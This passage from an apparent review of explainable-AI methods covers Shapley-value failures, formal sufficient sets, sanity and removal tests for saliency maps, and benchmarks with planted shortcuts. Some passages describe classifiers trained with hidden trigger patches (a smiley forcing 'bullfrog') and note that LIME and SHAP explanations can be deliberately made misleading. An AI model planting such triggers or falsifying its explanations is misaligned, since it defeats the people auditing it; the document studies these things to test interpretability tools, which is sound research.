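A sufficient set meets only half of Woodward's conditions for an explanation. It yields a true rule, such as "if x₁ is 1, A flags the payment", but the rule covers no input that gets a different verdict. With 0/1 inputs, contrastive sets supply what is missing, because each feature has only one other value. A's set {x₁, x₂}, for example, means that setting both signs to 0 flips the verdict. For an income or a pixel, a contrastive set supplies only part of what is missing, because it guarantees that some new value would flip the verdict but doesn't give that value.

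### When Shapley values disagree

Call a feature relevant to a verdict if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. By the duality, relevant features are also the ones that appear in minimal contrastive sets. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that a measure of importance should at least give zero to irrelevant features and something other than zero to relevant ones. Shapley values can fail on both counts at once, as in this small model from Létoffé and colleagues:

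| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

We want to explain the model's output at (1, 1), which is 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set and x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP's baseline is the average output, which is 0.75 if all four inputs are equally likely. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average by 0.25, to 1. If x₂ = 1 is already known, the average is 1.25, and learning x₁ lowers it by 0.25. These two changes average to 0, which is x₁'s Shapley value. Learning x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x₂ gets 0.25 and ranks above x₁ despite being irrelevant.

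Classifiers with yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. One classifier in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. At (1, 0, 1), x₁ and x₂ alone determine the output of 0, yet x₃ gets a Shapley value of 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, yet x₁ gets 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, some classifier has an input at which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value and a relevant one gets zero. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with this problem whose inputs are continuous and whose outputs vary smoothly with them.

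A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure how features affect the expected output, and x₂ does affect it when x₁ is unknown. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, so their proofs show that two measures conflict, not that one has been miscalculated. But a person asking about this output wants to know what it depended on. When x₁ is 1, no change to x₂ alters the output, but setting x₁ to 0 does. On Woodward's account, x₁ therefore belongs in the explanation, yet the Shapley ranking places x₂ above it.

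The SHAP software adds further errors because it normally estimates the values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with the exact rankings for 3,200 inputs from six datasets. Only 113 of SHAP's rankings (3.5%) had every pair of features in the right order.

### Repairs

Yu and colleagues define a feature's formal feature attribution as the proportion of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. In the income example, education gets 1 because it is in both sets, while hours and marital status each get 1/2. Every other feature gets 0, including relationship, which LIME and SHAP both gave some importance. For the small networks, the attributions are (1/2, 1/2) for A and (1, 1) for B.

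This measure ignores the size of the sets, though a feature that suffices alone arguably deserves more credit than one of ten that suffice together. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, which divides one unit of credit equally among the members of each set. In A, each input is the only member of one of two sets and gets 1/2. In B, the two inputs share a single set and also get 1/2 each, so the weighted version doesn't distinguish the two networks.

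Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output when the features in S are known with 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. These corrected scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. In the four-row model above, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. But A and B both get (0.5, 0.5), as they do from ordinary Shapley values, so distinguishing "either is enough" from "both are needed" requires looking at the sufficient sets themselves.

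A program called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They report essentially no correlation, but average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. These figures indicate how often the choice of definition matters in practice, but not which ranking is right, because nuSHAP's scores were the standard of comparison.

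### What the guarantee costs

Fast algorithms can find minimal sufficient sets for decision trees and several other simple families of models, but the task is very hard for some others. For some classifiers, computer scientists believe that even deciding whether a single feature is relevant is harder than solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that a similar difficulty limits any repair of Shapley values. For one type of logic circuit, a program can compute Shapley values quickly, but deciding relevance is NP-complete. A corrected value that was zero for exactly the irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so no program could compute it quickly for these circuits unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly.

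Finding only some of the sets can still give a useful approximation. Yu and colleagues tested this on models made of many small decision trees that classified images of 10 by 10 pixels, for which they could find every set and so knew the exact answer. On the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 3, the total error over the 100 pixels was 5.7 after ten seconds of search and 2.7 after twenty minutes. SHAP's error was 10.1 and LIME's was 11.5, though each took less than a second and neither was designed to estimate this quantity.

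Researchers are still extending the approach in 2026, mostly to models far smaller than a modern language model. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) extends it to finite automata, simple machines that read a word one letter at a time and accept or reject it. One automaton in the paper accepts "bbbbb". Tracing its steps suggests that the first two letters were responsible, since they already lead to an accepting state. But the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in third place, so the third letter is enough by itself, which the complete trace does not reveal.

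Another of their automata rejects the string "ceccd". The "e" in second place is sufficient for rejection if each of the other letters can be replaced only by a single letter. If each can be replaced by a longer string, the "c" after the "e" has to stay too. Sufficient sets need no baseline, but someone must still choose the range of inputs that the guarantee covers, and a different range can give a different explanation.

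The usual range is every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. In the income example, the total of −0.001 comes from the least favourable combination of marital status, occupation, relationship and sex. If that total had been slightly above zero, education and hours would not have been sufficient, even if no real person had that combination. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that including combinations that never occur makes the sets longer than necessary and harder for people to use.

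The effect could be severe for images. Létoffé and colleagues point out that contrastive sets correspond to adversarial examples, inputs altered in a few places so that the model changes its verdict. Suppose altering any one of 100 separate patches of a photograph could flip a classifier's verdict. By the duality, every sufficient set must then include at least one pixel from each patch. The proof would be valid, but the map would show at least 100 pixels scattered across the whole picture.

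One solution is to check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, as nuSHAP does for complex models. This is fast and leaves out most absurd combinations. But the guarantee then covers only the sample, and it can become trivial. If no other image in the sample has the same values at three particular pixels, those three pixels count as sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample. This happens more easily when inputs have many features.

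Even a full proof covers only input values, not what they represent. Suppose a program proved that certain pixels in a tissue image guarantee the verdict "tumour". If those pixels were both bright and cancerous, the proof would be compatible with the network responding to either brightness or cancer. A pathologist would still need a slide on which the healthy tissue is bright to tell which.

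## Testing maps by scrambling the model or removing inputs

A saliency map can explain a verdict only if it is at least roughly true of the model, but for most networks nobody knows what the correct map would look like. Two kinds of test work without a correct map for comparison. One scrambles the model and checks whether the map changes. The other removes the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and checks whether the model's score falls. Both can be run on networks that people use, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns the worst case.

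### Scrambling the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two scrambling tests. The parameter randomisation test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, makes a new map for the same image, and compares it with the original. The tester then scrambles the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. A map that still looks the same at the end cannot depend on anything the network learned.

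The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a fresh copy of the network on them. The copy can only memorise the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained their copy until it matched more than 95% of these labels, but it did no better than chance on new images. If the copy's maps match those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot depend on how images relate to their labels. For example, if a network retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan, that map would explain nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

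Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through each ReLU, which makes the maps look crisp. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason.

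Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's own value or its distance from the baseline, so the picture remains visible whatever the slopes are. But the signs of the numbers changed so much that the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. A heatmap that displays only the size of each number doesn't show these sign changes.

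Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one small random filter. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. This pattern stays the same across a uniform region but changes at an edge, so edges stand out without any training. Someone who expected the bird's outline to matter could find such a map convincing.

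### Why a map might not change

A map can stay the same when the model is scrambled and still be correct. Suppose we change the weights of network A from 1 and 1 to 3 and 2, so that it calculates min(1, 3x₁ + 2x₂). The correct gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0) both before and after the change, because the weighted sum is above the cap of 1 in both cases.

The choice of task can have a similar effect. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, in which case its map and the trained network's map should both highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first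 of two groups of classes. Untrained networks gave maps that covered both photographs, while the trained network's maps covered only the espresso. Guided backpropagation did as well here as the ordinary gradient. Its maps evidently do depend on the model on some tasks, but a test that both methods pass gives no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish existing methods.

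Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a common measure of similarity between two maps favors noisy methods. The measure depends on the covariance between matching patches, which is zero for independent noise, so a method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they scored so well on these tests.

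Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the water in a photograph, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a correct map should leave the water blank both before and after scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When they scrambled one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not change much either.

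Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling a model enough to change its behaviour should change the map. But they recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass, because a different test can reverse the ranking. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient under scrambling, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions of each image and measured how far the score fell.

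Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the parameter test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, which cancels some of the noise, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse on it than on the original test. The other version drops the similarity measure and asks how disordered the map's numbers are. It sorts them into bins and calculates their entropy from the proportion p_b in each bin:

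H = −Σ p_b log p_b

The score is the relative increase in the map's entropy after the whole network is randomized, (H after − H before) / H before. A faithful map should become more disordered, while a method that always returned noise would score about zero. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) also describes the opposite test, which changes the network but not its behaviour. The map should then stay the same. Suppose someone records B's warning signs on a scale from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and changes the formula to max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) to compensate. The payment at (1, 1) becomes (2, 2) and still scores 1. The gradient is still (1, 1), but gradient times input doubles from (1, 1) to (2, 2), even though the network gives every payment the same score as before.

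### Deletion and insertion

The removal tests leave the model alone and alter the input. To calculate a deletion score, the tester ranks the pixels by their attributions and replaces them with a filler, such as black or a blurred copy of the image, starting with the highest. After each step, the tester records the probability the model gives to its original verdict. As Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write it, the score is the average of these probabilities over all N steps:

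deletion = (1/N) × Σ p(verdict after replacing the top k pixels), for k = 1 to N

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from the filler and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

Researchers who work with text often use two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the verdict's probability when the highlighted words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, and should be low. This is much weaker than logical sufficiency, because the tester tries only one replacement for the other words.

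A test that removes one input at a time can mislead, as Network A shows. Its score at (1, 1) falls only when we remove both inputs, so the attribution (0, 0) from occlusion would pass the test and (0.5, 0.5) from Integrated Gradients would fail. If the test removed both inputs together, these results would be reversed.

Using both text measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, avoids this problem. If we highlight only x₁ and use scores in place of probabilities, both measures are 0 for A, so x₁ is enough for the score but not needed. For B, both are 1, so x₁ is needed but not enough.

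Deletion and insertion scores can also conflict for the same ranking. Suppose A receives a third input, x₃, that does not affect its output. The table gives the scores for three rankings of the inputs.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.33 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.67 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Deletion scores the last ranking no worse than the second, even though the last one puts the irrelevant input first. Insertion does score the last ranking worse, but it gives the first two the same score. The best deletion score any map of this network could get is 0.33, so a raw score means little until we compare it with the scores of other rankings.

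### Inputs the model has never seen

A photograph with patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that when the score falls, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of those features or the unfamiliar look of the damaged image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs, but only 0.5% accurate when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

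They therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). For every training and test image, the tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each ranking at each level. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% removed:

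| Ranking used to remove pixels | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41% |

Three well-known methods did worse than random guessing. VarGrad, which ranks pixels by how much their gradients vary across 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. Part of the problem was that the three methods' rankings put pixels that count strongly against a class last, though these pixels carry information too. When Hooker and colleagues squared each pixel's score before ranking, the three methods did slightly better than random.

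Smooth maps may have an advantage in this test. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks lost no accuracy on a set of small photographs until 70% of the pixels, chosen by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did well. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its results to about the same level. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can probably make up for scattered gaps more easily than for one large hole. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies completeness.

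A more basic objection is that remove-and-retrain tests different networks from the one that produced the map. According to *GANMEX* (2020), it is more a measure of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a map correctly highlights the watermark that made a classifier answer "horse". If the watermark is removed from every photograph, a new network can learn to recognise manes instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for simple rules that use one of two redundant features and ignore the other. They argue that it does not affect deep networks, which can use every input, but a network that relied almost entirely on a watermark would behave much like such a rule.

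The holes themselves can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map highlights the object, so the tester cuts it out. A retrained network can then answer perfectly by checking which side has the hole, and the good map gets a bad result. If C is the class, M is the pattern of missing pixels and x′ is the image after filling, the information that x′ carries about C is

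I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the pattern of holes. The third is the information that pattern would add for someone who already had the filled image. If the holes are plainly visible, the third term is zero and does not offset the class information leaked by the pattern.

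Rong and colleagues' correction, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the holes hard to detect, so the last two terms roughly cancel. Methods then ranked much the same whether the tester removed the most or the least important pixels first. Retraining also made so little difference that they could skip it, cutting computation by up to 99%. But an image with a smooth patch where a horse's head should be still doesn't look like a real photograph. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also notes that ROAD works only for images, because the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

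### Recent results

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used both kinds of test on a small network that recognises 38 hand signs with about 96% accuracy. They calculated deletion and insertion scores for 200 test images, using a blurred copy of each image as the filler.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
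| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced tighter maps around the fingers. These maps looked more precise but scored worse on both measures, apparently because the network also uses the rest of the hand. When Ahmed and Syfullah scrambled the network's last stage and output layer, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform.

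They conclude that the network's predictions follow the signing hand and not the background. The results support this, but random removal is a weak baseline. Blurring destroys the details of a hand but barely alters a plain wall, so a hand detector that didn't use the network might also have scored well. Comparing Grad-CAM with such a detector would have been a harder test.

The choice of filler can determine whether a method beats random removal. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The table shows deletion scores for Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a version of attention rollout that accounts for the class.

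| Replacement for removed patches | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, both methods were hardly better than chance. The black and white fillers lay outside the range of values in any test scan, so even a badly placed patch could disrupt the model's output. The difference between the methods and random removal was clearest with attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations without painting over it.

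The target class also matters. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, much better than ordinary attention rollout's 0.413. But Grad-CAM's map is specific to one class, while attention rollout ignores the class. When Poolpol and colleagues combined Grad-CAM's maps for all three classes, its score rose to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's. Testers also have to choose whether to track the probability of the model's verdict or of the true class. The two classes often differed here because the model was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues list patch size as another choice that can affect the results, though they did not vary it.

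A random ranking sometimes scores better than attribution methods on removal tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports results for an ImageNet classifier on a removal measure where lower is better. Random ranking scored 3.57, Integrated Gradients 4.84, occlusion 5.21 and Grad-CAM++ 5.96. On a second measure, Integrated Gradients beat random ranking, but occlusion and Grad-CAM++ still did worse than random. One possible reason is that holes scattered across a photograph disrupt a network more than a single compact hole, even one that covers the object.

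Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion, so a good score on those tests is not independent evidence that the maps are faithful. They also took steps during training to discourage "pixel-level shortcut artifacts". Without such steps, a map might score well by highlighting pixels whose removal disrupts the classifier's output, whether or not the classifier used them to reach its verdict.

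### From a passed test to a reason

Passing a scrambling test is evidence that a map depends on the network's weights, although noise can pass some versions of the test. Passing a removal test is evidence that the highlighted region affects the score, for example because blurring it lowers the score faster than blurring random regions. Published scores are usually averages over many images, so they don't guarantee that the map for a particular image is faithful. An engineer who wants to explain one verdict should run the removal test on that input too.

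Even then, the map may not explain the verdict. Ahmed and Syfullah took five images that their network had misclassified and drew two Grad-CAM maps for each, one for the correct sign and one for the sign the network chose. In all five, both maps covered the same hand. The network most often confused two signs that both use a fist and thumb, and Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid was too coarse to show the difference between them. Blurring the hand would probably lower the scores of both signs, which would confirm that the network depends on the hand but not explain why it chose the wrong sign. Finding that out would require changing the position of the thumb, or some other detail of the hand, and seeing when the verdict changes.

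## Testing maps against known answers and against each other

Scrambling and removal tests can expose a bad map, but they don't show what a correct one would look like. To create a case with a known answer, researchers can train a model that has to depend on one feature and confirm that it does. They then check whether the map highlights that feature.

### Planting a feature

Adding a watermark to every horse photograph would not be enough, because the network could ignore the watermark and recognise the horses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled this out by spoiling the labels first. They kept each image's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that used only the original picture could then expect an accuracy of at most

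max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so nothing in the original picture helps to predict them. Zhou and colleagues then added a feature, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label was positive. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using that feature. On 200 test images, guessing would reach 60% accuracy only about 0.3% of the time, and practically never 95%.

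In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) set out to test maps on models whose important features were known in advance. Zhou and colleagues object that the benchmark didn't guarantee this, because a network trained to classify backgrounds could ignore a foreground object that also matched the label. A low attribution for the object might then be correct.

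A network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has it at the bottom. A network could look only at the top edge and assign the image to the second class if that edge is empty. A map that highlights the empty edge would then be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted every place where a planted feature could have appeared.

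They trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five planted changes: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of a map's total attribution, ignoring signs, should have fallen inside the changed region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but the regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The methods usually detected a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, greys out patches of the image, which can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one.

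The 100% standard is a little too strict. High accuracy shows that pixels outside the region rarely change the verdict, but they may still change the score, which is what an attribution divides among the pixels. Even so, a map that puts a third of its total attribution outside the region would be a poor guide to why the network gave its verdict.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted features that were easier to see. They trained image classifiers to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contained a certain patch. A smiley emoji, for example, made one classifier answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They ran 16 attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector on 100 pictures with patches, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true outline.

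Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including the gradient, LIME and sampled Shapley values, beat it modestly on average. The measure can underrate useful maps. A map that highlighted only the smiley's mouth would correlate poorly with the whole patch but could still help an engineer see what was wrong. The measure may also favour occlusion, which covers compact squares much like the patches. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, large features and sets of features.

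### Shortcuts nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who, unlike the researchers in these experiments, doesn't know what to look for. She receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and nobody has told her that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

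Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the verdict switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the verdict switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

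The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age. The numbers measure visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network's map of a tagged X-ray, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
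| Normal network's map of a tagged X-ray, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of an untagged X-ray, with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a fair degree when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network relies on it. The methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what they had planted.

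The last row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gave her almost the same maps for the faulty network as for the normal one. The other methods' maps differed, but the maps of two separately trained networks might differ anyway, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Casper and colleagues likewise criticize attribution methods in general for describing only how a model handles images the user already has.

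Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned of a possible shortcut. The maps made people warier but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a user-defined concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may.

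### Planted words and newer models

Researchers can plant shortcuts in text as well. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these words. Yet they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) ran similar tests on text classifiers, including the transformer BERT, with four common attribution methods. Some versions of these methods that earlier researchers had dismissed found the planted words better than the versions those researchers had recommended.

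In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) split the internal activity of the language model GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features and used attribution methods to rank them. They then compared pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. Their measure is the probability that a feature which should rank highly outranks one which shouldn't, so 0.5 is chance. The methods scored 0.792 when a sentence gained a word that expressed sentiment, but only 0.520 when it lost one. Like the bird maps, the methods detected what was present much better than what was missing.

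Two other 2026 tests had better results. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method that divides the credit for a verdict between an image and its accompanying text. In a medical classifier, the text received 71.7% of the credit before a hospital marker was planted in the image, and the image received 77.7% afterward. Removing the marker changed the verdict from "abnormal" to "normal". Across the experiments, the method flagged every shortcut planted in an image and 73.8% of those planted in text, with no false alarms. The groups were small, at most 15 inputs each, and the method needs shortcut-free inputs to establish what is normal for the model.

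The other, *Hide and Seek* (2026), varied how often a shortcut accompanied the label, from never to always. The method's attributions to real concepts fell as image classifiers relied more on the shortcut. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Both are based on averages at 11 settings, so they don't measure how well the method explains a single verdict.

Anyone testing attributions for a chatbot must also decide whether they should explain a single word or the whole judgement. Suppose a reply begins "The applicant seems", and the next word is "risky". An attribution might give most of the credit for "risky" to "seems", a word the model wrote itself. This could be correct for the score of that word, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt led to the judgement. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to treat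 such an attribution as an explanation of the judgement, and argues that no single standard can evaluate attributions for such models. A method could pass a test about the next word and still miss a shortcut that the testers planted in the prompt.

### An expert's outline

Researchers often test maps of chest X-rays by asking radiologists to outline the disease and measuring how much of the outline the map covers. But the network may have relied on something else, as a classifier did with the watermark on the horse photographs. Zhou and colleagues imagine a specialist cancer centre that prints a timestamp in the corner of its X-rays. If a network learned to predict cancer from the timestamp alone, a correct map would not overlap the outlined tumour.

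Overlap with the outline therefore measures plausibility, unless researchers know that the network uses the outlined region. They could test this by checking whether the verdict changes when they replace the tumour with healthy-looking tissue, and stays the same when they alter the timestamp and other parts of the image. Even then, the outline would only approximate the region the network uses, which might include the tumour's edge but not its centre.

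Evidence that readers mark in a text has the same limitation. Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on other tests often miss the words people marked in the ERASER benchmark, but this doesn't show that the methods are wrong.

### When methods disagree about one model

Without a known answer, many people compare several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found disagreements. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the attribution values were not comparable across methods.

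Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures takes the k highest-ranked features from each of two methods and calculates the proportion they share:

agreement = (number of features in both lists) / k

For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, the comparison used lists of five features (k = 5). Any two such lists must share at least three features, so agreement can't fall below 0.6, and a high score is weak evidence that the methods agree. For news articles, with k = 11, a stricter measure counted only shared words that had the same rank in both lists, and most pairs of methods scored under 0.1.

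For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a fit like LIME's, shared 95% of their top features when the features were large patches. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

On the COMPAS and credit data, the gradient usually agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is expected, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. For the same reason, two methods can give a feature opposite signs and both be right, as they were for network E, which had a negative slope but a positive Integrated Gradients attribution. One of the data scientists had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial according to one method and against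 it according to another, and concluded that the prediction could be trusted only if the first was right, although both could have been.

Disagreement between methods does no harm if people know what each one measures, but many people in one survey apparently did not. Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

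Agreement between methods does not prove that their explanations are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement as something developers can train a model to produce, and Krishna and colleagues cite evidence that people can deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading. Methods can also agree because they share a bias.

### Favourite positions and favourite words

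Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases in BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT. They trained both on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no position or word could help predict the label. The models performed at about chance on new sequences. Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in each of 1,000 test sequences, and repeated this for ten training runs.

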